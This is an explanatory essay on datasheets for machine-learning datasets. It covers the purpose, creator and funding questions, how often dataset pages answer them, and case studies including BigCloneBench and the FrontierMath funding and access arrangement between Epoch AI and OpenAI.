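# Datasheets for datasets: what the motivation, funding, composition and provenance answers disclose, and how often they are missing

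## What a datasheet is and what it is for

A datasheet is a document in which the people who made a machine-learning dataset answer a standard list of questions about it: why they made it, who paid for it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and who will maintain it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which they circulated as a draft in March 2018 and published in final form in 2021.

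A dataset is a collection of examples that developers use to train or test a machine-learning model. Each example is called an instance, and might be an image, an exam question or a patient record. A benchmark is a dataset with a scoring rule, so that people can compare how different models perform on it.

Most people who use a benchmark had no part in making it, and its files usually show little about who chose the instances, what larger pool they came from, who decided which answers were correct, or what the makers threw away. The meaning of a model's score depends on all of this. A model can do well on a benchmark and badly in use if the benchmark's instances differ from the cases the model later encounters. Gebru and colleagues worried about this mismatch most in areas such as criminal justice and hiring.

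Labeled Faces in the Wild, a face-recognition benchmark from 2007, is a useful example, partly because Gebru and colleagues later wrote an example datasheet for it. Its makers, Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, describe it in *Labeled Faces in the Wild* as 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. The photographs come from news articles on the web, and each is labeled with the name of the person at its center. The main task is pair matching, in which a program must decide whether two photographs show the same person. Nobody who appears in the training pairs appears in the test pairs, so a program cannot succeed by memorizing faces. In a later survey, also titled *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues counted more than 50 papers that had improved on the benchmark in some respect, with accuracy on parts of it approaching 100%.

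A score near 100% on *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a face-recognition benchmark, does not show that software works on nearly everyone. The benchmark's home page warns against this reading and lists the gaps in the photographs, which include very few children, no babies, very few people over 80 and relatively few women, with little or no representation of many ethnicities. Someone with only the image files would have to go through thousands of faces to find these gaps. The page also explains that the dataset was published to help research on face verification and is no substitute for thorough testing of a commercial product before deployment.

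### The model from electronics

The name comes from the electronics industry, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with every component. An engineer choosing a capacitor can look up its operating temperature range, tolerance, dimensions and pin connections, and see a plot of how its capacitance changes over a thousand hours. In their 2018 draft, Gebru and colleagues cite a 2-page datasheet for resistors and a 56-page one for semiconductors. They had three to five pages in mind for datasets.

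"Datasheets for Datasets" compares datasets to electronic components because of two similarities. First, a component may end up in a system whose purpose has little to do with the component, and a small deviation that looks harmless on the workbench can cause serious trouble in that system. According to the paper, a skewed dataset behaves in much the same way. Second, the properties that matter depend on the use. Engineers care far more about the temperature range of a resistor that will carry high voltage than about that of a thin-film resistor on a motherboard. Similarly, a dataset for training a model to recognize people from around the world should contain a representative sample of them, which a dataset of faces with a narrower purpose might not need.

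The parallel with hardware datasheets is weaker on incentives, as the draft acknowledges. A hardware builder would never buy a component without a datasheet, and a seller who fails to state a component's limits can be liable when it fails. But machine-learning practitioners were already training models on datasets whose limits they did not understand, and it is often hard to trace a model's failure to its data in a way that would make anyone liable. Datasheets for datasets therefore started without the buyer demand and seller liability that had helped make hardware datasheets universal.

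### Two aims

Gebru and colleagues wrote the questions for two groups. They want dataset creators to reflect on how they make, release and maintain a dataset, including their assumptions and the harm that might follow from its use. They want dataset consumers to have the information they need to choose a suitable dataset and avoid misusing it. In the final text, they also mention other possible readers, such as policy makers, journalists and people whose data is in the dataset. They add a secondary benefit, which is that a researcher who cannot get a dataset might use its datasheet to build a similar one.

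The 2018 draft gives a more specific version of the consumer's aim for benchmarks. A user who knows how a model performed on a dataset should be able to tell what that performance means and when to be comfortable using the model. The final text does not state this aim explicitly, but it is probably the most useful one to keep in mind when reading a benchmark's datasheet.

The two aims favor somewhat different documents. Open questions that take time to answer are good for reflection, while someone comparing ten datasets in an afternoon would rather have short facts in a standard order. Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 publications on dataset documentation tools in *From Reflection to Repair* and found this division across the field, with datasheets among the tools that aim mainly at reflection. They also found that the original proposals gave no evidence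 that the tools' questions made creators more reflective or helped consumers analyze datasets better. The datasheet's aims are therefore best read as its designers' intentions, although other researchers later evaluated some of the more widely adopted tools.

### The questions

The 2021 version has 57 questions in seven sections, which roughly follow the life of a dataset.

| Section | Questions | What the creators describe |
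|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 4 | They give the purpose of the dataset, who made it and on whose behalf, and who funded it. |
| Composition | 16 | They describe the instances: what these are, how many there are, whether they are a sample of something larger, what labels, splits and errors they have, and whether any of the content is confidential, offensive or sensitive. |
| Collection process | 12 | They explain how they obtained the data and over what period, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people in the data knew and consented. |
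| Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling | 4 | They list what they did to the raw data, and whether the raw data and the software are still available. |
| Uses | 6 | They report past uses, suggest further ones and name tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. |
| Distribution | 7 | They set out how, when and under what license or other restrictions they will release the dataset. |
| Maintenance | 8 | They name whoever will host and support the dataset, and explain how they will handle corrections, updates, old versions and outside contributions. |

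Seven of the 57 questions, one at the end of each section, invite other comments, and the remaining 50 ask about specific subjects. Nine of those 50 apply only to datasets that relate to people. Gebru and colleagues recommend reading this category broadly enough to include any text written by people, so all nine apply to most language benchmarks.

Many of the 57 questions also have several parts. One question in the composition section covers whether the dataset depends on outside resources such as websites, whether those resources will stay available and unchanged, whether an official archived copy exists, and whether any fees or licenses apply. A creator can easily answer one part and miss the other three.

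Funding and provenance are two of the subjects that matter most to a skeptical reader. A datasheet covers funding with a single question in the motivation section, where creators should name the funder and give the name and number of any grant. It has no separate section for provenance, meaning where the data came from and who did what to it before release. A reader has to piece that together from the collection and preprocessing sections, the composition questions about sampling and outside resources, and a distribution question about third-party restrictions on the data. An auditor who wants to report how often creators disclose provenance must first decide which of these questions to count.

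None of the datasheet's 57 questions is about the scoring rule, a gap that affects benchmarks in particular. The 2018 draft included a request for recommended evaluation measures, alongside the data splits, and a question about whether the way the creators collected and processed the data served their stated purpose. The final list omits the evaluation measures and the question about purpose. The datasheet is a format for datasets in general, and a benchmark's creators could fill in every section without explaining how to score a model or why the score measures what they say it measures, although they could add this under "other comments".

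### When creators answer, and how the questions took shape

Gebru and colleagues intend creators to use the datasheet from the start of their work. Creators should read the composition and collection questions before they gather data, and answer them once they have finished. They should read the preprocessing questions before they clean or label the data, and answer them afterwards. They should answer the distribution and maintenance questions before release.

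Some of the questions help a dataset's creators only if they read them early. A team that reads the question about consent before collecting data can still ask people for consent or choose another source, but a team that first reads it on the day of release can only report that it did not ask. A datasheet started that late may still help consumers, but it is much less useful to the creators. The same is true of datasheets that outsiders write for existing datasets, such as the example Gebru and colleagues wrote for Labeled Faces in the Wild more than ten years after the dataset's release.

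The list of datasheet questions took about two years to settle. Gebru and colleagues wrote a first set from their own experience and tried it on two datasets. One was Labeled Faces in the Wild, and the other was a collection of movie reviews by Bo Pang and Lillian Lee that researchers use to test whether a program can tell positive from negative opinions. They chose these two largely because their existing documentation was exemplary, which made many of the answers easy to find. This was a sensible way to find gaps and redundancies in the questions, but it was an easy test because most datasets have much poorer records.

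They then gave the questions to product teams at two large US technology companies and in some cases helped the teams fill them in. As a result, they reworded questions that invited a bare yes or no, created the section on uses, and dropped a separate section on legal and ethical considerations. That section had come last in the 2018 draft and included questions about harm, unfair advantage and compliance with the EU's data protection law. Product teams were more likely to answer such questions when they were spread across the stages of the dataset's life than when they were grouped in one section. Questions about consent, for example, are now in the section on the collection process.

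In response to a review by lawyers, Gebru and colleagues also removed questions that asked outright whether a dataset complied with regulations and added factual ones that bear on compliance. For example, creators can say whether and how they notified people without making a legal judgment about whether the notice was sufficient. Readers should expect to judge compliance themselves from these facts.

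### Limits

Gebru and colleagues do not regard the list as binding. They expect datasheets to differ between fields and organizations, and they note that some questions suit academics who release data to the public better than companies that build datasets for internal use. They advise creators to skip questions that do not apply. Creators may also be unable to answer some questions that do apply, and the paper recommends answering as much as possible rather than abandoning the datasheet.

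"Datasheets for Datasets" also says that the process is not meant to be automated, because a program that filled in the answers would remove the occasion for reflection. Some later tools nevertheless draft the answers automatically. The paper acknowledges that writing a datasheet always takes time, that a constantly changing dataset is hard to document this way, and that creators cannot foresee every use or detect every bias.

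Perhaps the most important limit for a dataset's consumers is that a datasheet consists of its writers' statements, and the workflow includes no step in which anyone else checks them against the data. For example, in the datasheet that Gebru and colleagues wrote for Labeled Faces in the Wild, the answer about the number of instances gives 5,749 people, but a table gives 5,649. The datasheet also reports 1,680 people with two or more images and 4,069 with one, which add up to 5,749, so the table is almost certainly wrong. This error is harmless and a reader can catch it by adding two numbers, but most answers in a datasheet can't be checked this way.

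### Related formats

Datasheets are one kind of structured documentation, meaning a description of a dataset that follows a set template. Bender and Friedman's data statements are a similar proposal for language datasets. Dataset nutrition labels give users a quick overview of a dataset, with items such as missing values, summary statistics and correlations, so that they can spot problems before they train a model. Google's *The Data Cards Playbook* defines data cards as structured summaries of the essential facts about a dataset that people need over the course of a project. Dataset cards describe datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models. Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* guide explains that each card is the dataset's README file, with an optional block of machine-readable metadata at the top for things like language, size and license.

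New formats have kept appearing, and 31 of the 51 tools that Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found date from 2022 to 2024. Because the templates differ, a missing funding answer does not mean quite the same thing in a datasheet as in a dataset card. Gebru and colleagues ask every creator who funded the dataset, whereas the Hugging Face card template marks the funding field as optional.

### What counts as an answer

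Whatever the template, creators can leave a section in place and put nothing useful in it. A stub is a section whose heading is present but whose content is absent, a placeholder, or too thin to answer the question. Suppose that the creators of an invented benchmark of 2,000 chemistry questions have to explain who collected the data and how much those people earned. They might respond in any of these ways:

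- **Empty:** the question appears with nothing under it. This is a stub.
- **Placeholder:** "To be added." This is a stub too. On Hugging Face the usual form is "More Information Needed", which the template contains from the start and which stays there until somebody replaces it.
- **Thin:** "Annotators collected the questions." This is a stub as well, although a program that only checks for text would count it as an answer. It leaves out who the annotators were and what they earned.
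- **Reasoned "unknown":** "Unknown. We took the questions from the archive of a closed web forum, which kept no record of who wrote them." This is not a stub. The reader learns that the information is missing and why, and can take that into account.
- **Full:** "Six chemistry teachers wrote the questions in spring 2024, and our university paid them $40 an hour."

A "not applicable" with a reason also counts as an answer, and so does a plain "no" where the question allows it. Answers with little detail are the hardest to classify, because two careful readers can disagree about whether a sentence is enough.

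A blank in a datasheet is ambiguous because Gebru and colleagues tell creators to skip questions that do not apply. It may mean that the question was irrelevant, or that the creators did not know the answer, preferred not to give it, or never got round to it. The example datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild has a blank after the question about when the data was collected, and "Unknown" after the one about ethical review. The question about dates clearly applies to a set of news photographs, so irrelevance cannot explain that blank, but the writers did not explain it, and a reader cannot tell which of the other reasons is right.

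## The motivation section: why the dataset was made and by whom

A datasheet opens with the motivation section, which includes questions about why the dataset was made and by whom. Gebru and colleagues included the section mainly to get creators to state their reasons for making a dataset. Both questions should be among the easiest in the datasheet to answer, since creators know who they are and usually know why they made the dataset.

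### The purpose question

Creators answer the purpose question by saying what the dataset is for, whether they had a specific task in mind, and whether they were trying to fill a specific gap. A reader who knows the task knows what the creators were selecting and labeling instances for. The gap shows what they found lacking in earlier datasets, and so what they probably took most care over. A reader with neither answer can still look through the instances, but has to guess which of their properties are deliberate.

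The example datasheet for Pang and Lee's movie reviews has a short and fairly complete answer. The task is to predict whether a piece of English text is positive or negative toward its topic, and the creators chose movie reviews because people often express such attitudes in them. A reader can infer that the creators were interested in opinions generally and used movie reviews as a convenient source. A reader can also see that a program that classifies movie reviews well might do much worse on complaints to a bank, even though they also express attitudes in English.

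A benchmark's stated purpose also defines what its scores are supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon (the ability of interest), a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. Readers can work out the task, and often the metric, from the files, but they usually need the creators to name the phenomenon. A model that scores 90% on GSM8K solved nine problems in ten, but the score is evidence about mathematical reasoning only if the problems are a good proxy for it. Nobody can assess this property, called construct validity, without knowing what the benchmark is meant to measure.

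Naming the phenomenon doesn't fully specify it, because words like "reasoning" mean different things to different people. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 78.2% of the papers defined the phenomenon they measured. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning the phenomenon, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. They recommend that creators state which definition they are using and which aspects they exclude. Creators could specify, for example, that repeating a memorized answer does not count as reasoning.

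A vague purpose makes it hard to say when someone is misusing a benchmark. Suppose the stated purpose of a set of arithmetic word problems is "to advance research on reasoning", and a company cites its model's score as evidence that the model can review contracts. This use doesn't conflict with the stated purpose, since reviewing contracts takes reasoning. If the stated purpose were "to test multi-step arithmetic in grade-school word problems", the mismatch would be obvious.

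A dataset may not serve its stated purpose, even when that purpose is precise. Gebru and colleagues caution that a datasheet is not meant to demonstrate construct validity, although it may contain enough information to show that it is missing. A benchmark's content can be much narrower than its description. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which presents a tool for finding test items relevant to a particular use, gives the example of someone who wants to know how well models write programming functions. The relevant items skew toward Python, so the results may be a poor guide for other languages.

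### A full answer and a thin one

Gebru and colleagues answered the purpose question for Labeled Faces in the Wild in two sentences. They wrote that the dataset provides images for studying face recognition in "unconstrained" conditions, where nobody controls the pose, lighting, focus or who the subjects are. The specific task is pair matching, in which a program compares two photographs.

A thin motivation answer might read, "We made Labeled Faces in the Wild to support research on face recognition." This is true but leaves out both the task and the conditions. An auditor who checks only whether a purpose is present would probably still count it.

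The task matters because "face recognition" also covers identification, in which a program searches a collection of faces for the person in a photograph. A program that wrongly matches one in every thousand pairs of different people would do very well at pair matching. But if the police used it to compare one photograph with those of 100,000 other people, it would produce about 100 false matches. With only the thin answer, a police force that relied on the pair-matching score would seem to be using the benchmark for its stated purpose. A reader of the full answer can see that the score does not establish how well a program would do in such a search. Later in the datasheet, Gebru and colleagues mention that some researchers have developed separate protocols for testing identification with the images. They also advise against using the dataset for high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement.

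Leaving out the conditions is less serious, because anyone who opens the image files can see that the photographs are not standardized. However, a reader could not tell whether the creators wanted this variety or only tolerated it.

Even the full answer omits what gap the dataset was supposed to fill, so a reader has to infer that earlier collections had too few photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions. The omission is small but notable, because the designers of the datasheet wrote this example themselves.

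### Benchmarks borrowed for other tasks

Researchers often test models on datasets that someone else built for a different task. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how often this happens. They used Papers With Code, a catalog of machine-learning papers and datasets that its users helped maintain. For each dataset, they compared the task it was designed for with the tasks of the papers that used it. ImageNet, for example, began as a benchmark for recognizing and locating objects in photographs, but researchers now regularly use it to evaluate programs that generate images.

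Their main analysis covers 960 datasets and 133 task communities, meaning groups of researchers who work on the same task. In more than half of these communities, researchers used borrowed datasets at least 57.8% of the time. For computer vision communities, the figure was 71.9%. Borrowing was much less common in language processing, where half of the communities did it less than 27.4% of the time. Image generation was an extreme case, where only 7.49% of papers evaluated on datasets designed for that task.

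In more than half of the communities, at least 62.5% of the different datasets in use were made for the community's own task, but researchers used these less than the borrowed ones. A shortage of purpose-built datasets therefore does not explain the borrowing. Koch and colleagues point to incentives: a good result on a famous benchmark helps legitimize a paper, and building a large dataset is slow and expensive.

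These figures show how common borrowing is and shouldn't be read as rates of misuse. Koch and colleagues stress that borrowing is not a problem in itself and that sharing datasets has been central to progress in the field. Their data also combines cases where researchers adapted a dataset to the new task, for instance by adding labels, with cases where they used it unchanged.

Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the language-model benchmarks they reviewed took at least some of their data from existing benchmarks. Others draw on exams written for people, and their questions can reflect the exam's original purpose. AIME, a mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on those questions would not predict how it does with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues advise anyone who reuses a dataset to document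 the reuse, report the original's strengths and limitations, and explain each change.

*How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) describes a case where reusing a dataset did serious harm. Clone detectors are programs that search software for duplicated code. BigCloneBench is a benchmark for measuring their recall, the share of known duplicates that they find. Its creators chose 43 common functions, such as copying a file, and searched a large collection of Java code for methods (named blocks of code) that might perform them. Human judges then decided whether each method performed the function. An automatic process paired methods that shared a function and labeled each pair as a clone, which produced nearly 9 million pairs from about 15,000 methods.

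The judges looked at one method at a time, never at pairs, and their instructions let them accept a method that also did unrelated things. So a method that only copies a file could count as a "clone" of a long method that copies a file as one minor step.

Other researchers later used BigCloneBench to train and test machine-learning systems meant to recognize when two pieces of code do the same job. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul checked 406 sampled pairs from the part of the benchmark where the two methods look least alike. They estimated that 93.9% of such pairs do not share the same main function, so they are mislabeled for this use. They also reviewed 179 papers that used BigCloneBench and estimated that the problem could affect results in 128 of them. Many of those papers report excellent scores, but the scores do not establish that the systems learned to recognize what code does. In earlier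 work that Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul cite, a simple model that only matched names in the code also did well.

"Could affect" is a weaker claim than "invalidates", and the study did not assess BigCloneBench as a test for finding near-copies. Still, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul can call the later use a misuse largely because they could identify the benchmark's original purpose and compare the two. I doubt a clear answer about purpose alone would have prevented the problem. The creators' papers defined the hardest type of clone as code that looks different but implements the same functionality, which is a much stricter standard than the judges applied. A reader would also have needed the judges' instructions to see the mismatch, and those belong in the answers about collection and labeling.

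Borrowing a dataset can also separate it from the people it describes. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers develop and use datasets, recounts the historian Joanna Radin's work on the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset. People have used it thousands of times as a "toy" classification exercise. Members of the Pima community had taken part in research, but diabetes and obesity did not fall significantly among them. A student who downloads the file for practice is unlikely to learn this unless the documentation includes it.

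### The creator question

The creator question covers both the team or research group that made the dataset and the company, institution or other organization on whose behalf they made it. With a full answer, readers can look up what the creators know about the subject and whether they have a stake in the results. If a company's model comes first on a benchmark the company built, the result may be sound, but readers would want to know about the connection. Naming the organization matters because a university team might build a dataset for a company, and naming only the team would hide the company's involvement.

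For Labeled Faces in the Wild, the answer lists Gary Huang, Manu Ramesh, Tamara Berg and Erik Learned-Miller, most of whom were at the University of Massachusetts Amherst when the dataset came out in 2007. The date is useful because researchers change institutions. A reader can infer that this was mainly an academic project and can look up the creators' other work. According to a later answer in the datasheet, Berg had collected the source photographs at Berkeley, so a reader can also tell that the team included someone with first-hand knowledge of where the images came from. A reader could not work out any of this from an answer like "a team of university researchers". But even the full answer omits on whose behalf the four were working, so a reader has to assume that it was the university.

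Information about who created datasets can also show how much a field depends on a few institutions. Koch and colleagues traced datasets to institutions through the last author of the paper that introduced each one, and found that twelve institutions accounted for more than half of about 43,000 dataset uses. They argue that this concentration gives a few powerful organizations a way to shape what the field works on, though they did not test whether it has that effect. This kind of analysis requires knowing who made each dataset, but *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems with AI evaluation, cites research showing that it is often difficult to trace who made a benchmark dataset, when and how.

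### How often creators answer

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2023), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the download pages of 100 popular machine-learning datasets, 25 on each of four sites. The sample was not limited to benchmarks. The table gives the share of pages where they found each piece of information.

| Site | Purpose | Creators |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 64% | 88% |
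| Kaggle | 52% | 96% |
| OpenML | 68% | 100% |
| UCI Machine Learning Repository | 44% | 60% |
| All four | 57% | 86% |

With 25 datasets per site, small differences between sites mean little. Hugging Face and OpenML, for example, differ by only one dataset in how many state a purpose. The gap between the purpose and creator columns is more informative. It probably exists because a site can display a creator's name from a standard form field, while somebody has to write an explanation of the purpose. Rondina and colleagues attribute many of the high rates in their study to such built-in fields.

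They also found descriptions of past uses on 95% of the pages, so a visitor is much more likely to learn what other people have done with a dataset than why its creators made it. This probably makes borrowing look more natural than it should, because a list of past uses does not show which task the dataset was made for.

Peer-reviewed datasets document their purpose much better. In *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) assessed datasets from the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference created the track partly because researchers were using datasets as benchmarks outside their original scope. In the final round of the assessment, all 30 datasets met the minimum standard for "context, purpose, motivation".

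Peer review is probably the main reason for the difference between 57% and 100%. A research paper has to explain why its dataset is worth having, or reviewers will reject it, and Bhardwaj and colleagues note that reporting a dataset's purpose is standard for publication. Datasets can be put on a download page without that review. But one sample consists of popular datasets of any age and the other of recent conference papers, so peer review may not account for the whole gap. A purpose missing from a download page may also be stated in a paper, though people who download the files without looking for the paper won't see it.

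The perfect score also reflects only a minimum standard. Bhardwaj and colleagues found weaker documentation for a related item, "requirements", which covers the plan for creating the dataset and how framing the problem can introduce bias. They recommend that creators explain how they turned a real-world problem into a machine-learning one. For Labeled Faces in the Wild, this would mean explaining why recognizing people in everyday photographs became a task of comparing two pictures at a time.

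## The funding question: who paid for the dataset

The third question in the motivation section of the 2021 version is "Who funded the creation of the dataset?" Creators who had a grant should add the grantor's name and the grant's name and number. Gebru and colleagues included the question to promote transparency about funding interests, which they thought might be particularly relevant for datasets made for research.

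The January 2020 draft by Gebru and colleagues had a broader question: "What support was needed to make this dataset?" Its examples of what to include were the funder, any grant, and details of any company or government agency that supported the work. A separate question covered the computing, money and energy used to collect the data. The final version omits that question and the mention of companies and agencies.

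The shorter 2021 question is easier to answer, but it lets creators leave more out. A company can support a dataset without paying for it, for instance by lending staff or giving the creators free use of its models. The word "support" covers this kind of help, but a creator could honestly answer the 2021 question without mentioning it. That question also prompts creators for details only about grants, not about contracts with companies.

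### What a funder's name lets a reader check

Many funders, such as the US National Science Foundation, have no stake in how a benchmark turns out, but a company that sells AI models benefits when its own models score well. The most basic use of a funder's name is therefore to check whether the funder also developed any of the models in the results.

If the funder is one of those developers, a reader would want to know whether it had the test items. A developer with the questions and answers could train a model on them, and the score would then partly reflect memorization. It could also run each new version of a model on the benchmark and keep whatever changes raise the score. No test item would then enter the training data, but the final score would still tend to overstate the model's performance on new problems of the same kind.

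A funder may also influence the content. It could push for more problems in areas where its models are strong, or fewer in areas where its models are weak. A reader who knows the funder can look for a slant in the choice of topics, although the creators' own tastes could produce the same slant.

The funding contract may also limit what the creators can disclose and who they can share the data with. Outsiders have trouble finding out about these terms because even the contract's existence may be confidential.

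A funder's name only shows a reader which of these issues to look into. Creators should also state on whose behalf they made the dataset and whether any third party restricts the data, and those answers may help. But none of the 57 questions covers whether a funder can see test items that other developers cannot.

### The FrontierMath case

Most of these issues arose together with FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that researches trends in AI, created it with the help of more than 60 mathematicians and announced it in November 2024. The problems were new and unpublished, so that they could not have been in a model's training data.

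Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that earlier models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had scored below 2% on a math benchmark. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI presented a new model, o3, which scored 25.2%. The public learned the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

Epoch AI published the fullest account of the arrangement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, after contributors and others had complained. Epoch AI approached several potential funders and then partnered with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark. According to a footnote, Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded a pilot.

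OpenAI had access to the FrontierMath problems and their solutions, but Epoch AI was finalizing a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive only the statements. Withholding the solutions was meant to let Epoch AI test OpenAI's models fairly. Epoch AI could evaluate any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else, including OpenAI's competitors.

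The agreement also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly revealing the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. For the several weeks in between, anyone who read the FrontierMath paper would have thought the benchmark had no ties to the companies it tested. Epoch AI then updated the paper and announced the partnership, but did not yet explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

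Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role either, even after the o3 announcement, according to a post on the forum LessWrong summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Their non-disclosure agreements only required them to keep the problems confidential. Most believed that their work would stay private and that only Epoch AI would use it. Any who did not want to help an AI company improve its models therefore had no chance to refuse.

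Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized. Meyer reported that Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's funding earlier, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Many contributors had not known that any AI company was involved. Epoch AI later acknowledged that the agreement had never stopped it from telling them that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it should have communicated with them more systematically.

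Epoch AI's statements about the holdout set were also confusing. Besiroglu's apology referred to it as already existing, while the later account describes it as unfinished. The 25.2% score therefore cannot have come from problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked. The confusion spread to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models. The paper calls the o3 result "somewhat controversial" because of OpenAI's funding and access, but describes the holdout set as though Epoch AI had held it back from the beginning.

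In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that even a finished holdout set would be inadequate, because OpenAI would have the statements of all 50 problems. He wanted to see how o3 did on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. This is a fair criticism, though its force depends on how hard the solutions are to obtain. A company with only the statements can't immediately train a model on the correct answers, but it could pay mathematicians to solve the problems, or it could write similar practice problems. The planned set would have made cheating slower and more expensive without ruling it out.

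None of this establishes that OpenAI misused its access. When Epoch AI later tested o3 itself, the model scored lower than OpenAI's headline figure. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a repost of a press report, gives several explanations more ordinary than OpenAI having trained on the problems. OpenAI may have given the model more computing power or better supporting software. The two tests also used different versions of the benchmark, one with 180 problems and the other with 290, and the o3 that OpenAI released was not the model it had previewed. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's.

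Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, told *Fortune* that the presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful". According to Meyer, Marcus wanted OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch AI, how much of a competitive advantage they gave it, and whether it had trained directly or indirectly on the material. Naming the funder would have met only a small part of this request, but it would have let people make the request in November, before the score came out.

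In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* described a FrontierMath test with much stricter limits on access. Epoch AI tested a Google DeepMind system of that name on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest problems. According to the paper, Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and retrieved the answers themselves, and the system's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, a record at the time. Epoch AI had a business relationship with Google DeepMind too, and lists this evaluation among its engagements with the company. The result is easier to trust than o3's because the developers did not see the problems, which a reader could not have learned from the funder's name.

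### What Epoch AI publishes now

Epoch AI promised to disclose sponsorship and data access agreements proactively, and to tell contributors about them before they take part. Its disclosures are now much better. As of November 2026, the *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it, and directs readers to a conflict of interest statement.

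Epoch AI's *Funders* page covers the whole organization. It lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with the amount, the month and either a specific purpose or "general support". The largest is $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. A second list covers work with companies and governments, although it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. This list includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, so Epoch AI has had business relationships with several of the companies whose models it evaluates.

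The second list shows that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath in 2024 and 2025, but it gives no amounts, so a reader cannot judge how much Epoch AI depended on the money. The entries are also very short. One for 2026, under OpenAI's name, reads "FrontierMath Data Audit". In June 2026, Epoch AI released a major update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It would be useful to know whether OpenAI's audit contributed to that update, since a funder that helps decide which problems to correct or remove has some influence over the content.

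The *Funders* page also discloses that Epoch AI invests part of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. These investments probably matter less than a contract with OpenAI, but a creator could answer the datasheet's funding question fully without mentioning them.

### Three answers for one benchmark

If Epoch AI had written a datasheet for FrontierMath, a minimal answer to the funding question might have read, "An AI company sponsored this benchmark." That would be inadequate, because without the company's name readers would not know whose scores to treat with caution. It would still have been useful to the mathematicians, some of whom might have declined to take part. Epoch AI says its agreement with the sponsor allowed it to tell them this much.

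Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page partially answers the funding question: "This project is supported by OpenAI." The sentence names the funder, so readers can see that OpenAI has a stake in the results. But "supported" could mean anything from free use of a model to full ownership of the problems, and the sentence doesn't mention access.

A full answer, written in early 2025 from the facts that Epoch AI has published, might look like this:

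> OpenAI paid us to write 300 problems and provided technical expertise. It owns the problems. It has all the statements, and all the solutions except those for a 50-problem holdout set that we are still finishing. It has agreed verbally not to train models on them. We may test any model and publish the results, but we need OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. We also needed its permission to name it publicly, which we received shortly before it announced o3. Nat Friedman funded an earlier pilot.

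Most of this goes beyond what the 2021 question requires. Creators who read the question literally could write only "OpenAI, with a pilot funded by Nat Friedman". A high completion rate for this question would therefore show that readers can usually find a name, but not whether they can learn anything about the funding terms.

### How often dataset pages name a funder

Rondina and colleagues found a funder named on only 6 of the 100 popular dataset pages they checked. Four were among the 25 pages on Hugging Face (16%) and two were among the 25 on Kaggle (8%). None were on OpenML or the UCI repository. The same 100 pages were far more likely to name the creators or give a purpose. Rondina and colleagues describe information about funders as important for accountability.

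The forms that creators fill in are probably part of the reason. The community template for Hugging Face dataset cards in 2023 had 17 subsections, none for funding. Hugging Face still had the highest rate of funding disclosure of the four sites, so a few creators evidently added the information without being asked.

Hugging Face's current template marks the "Funded by" line as optional, but not the "Curated by" line just above it. Other organizations have made the same distinction. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI development, adapted Hugging Face's template and requires the curators' names but not the funder's. The example metadata in Hugging Face's guide has no entry for a funder.

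A compulsory funding field would require a student who put a dataset together over a few weekends to write "nobody funded this", which is short and informative. Datasets with no funder are a reasonable argument for making the field optional, but the student's page could then have the same blank as the page of a company-funded benchmark.

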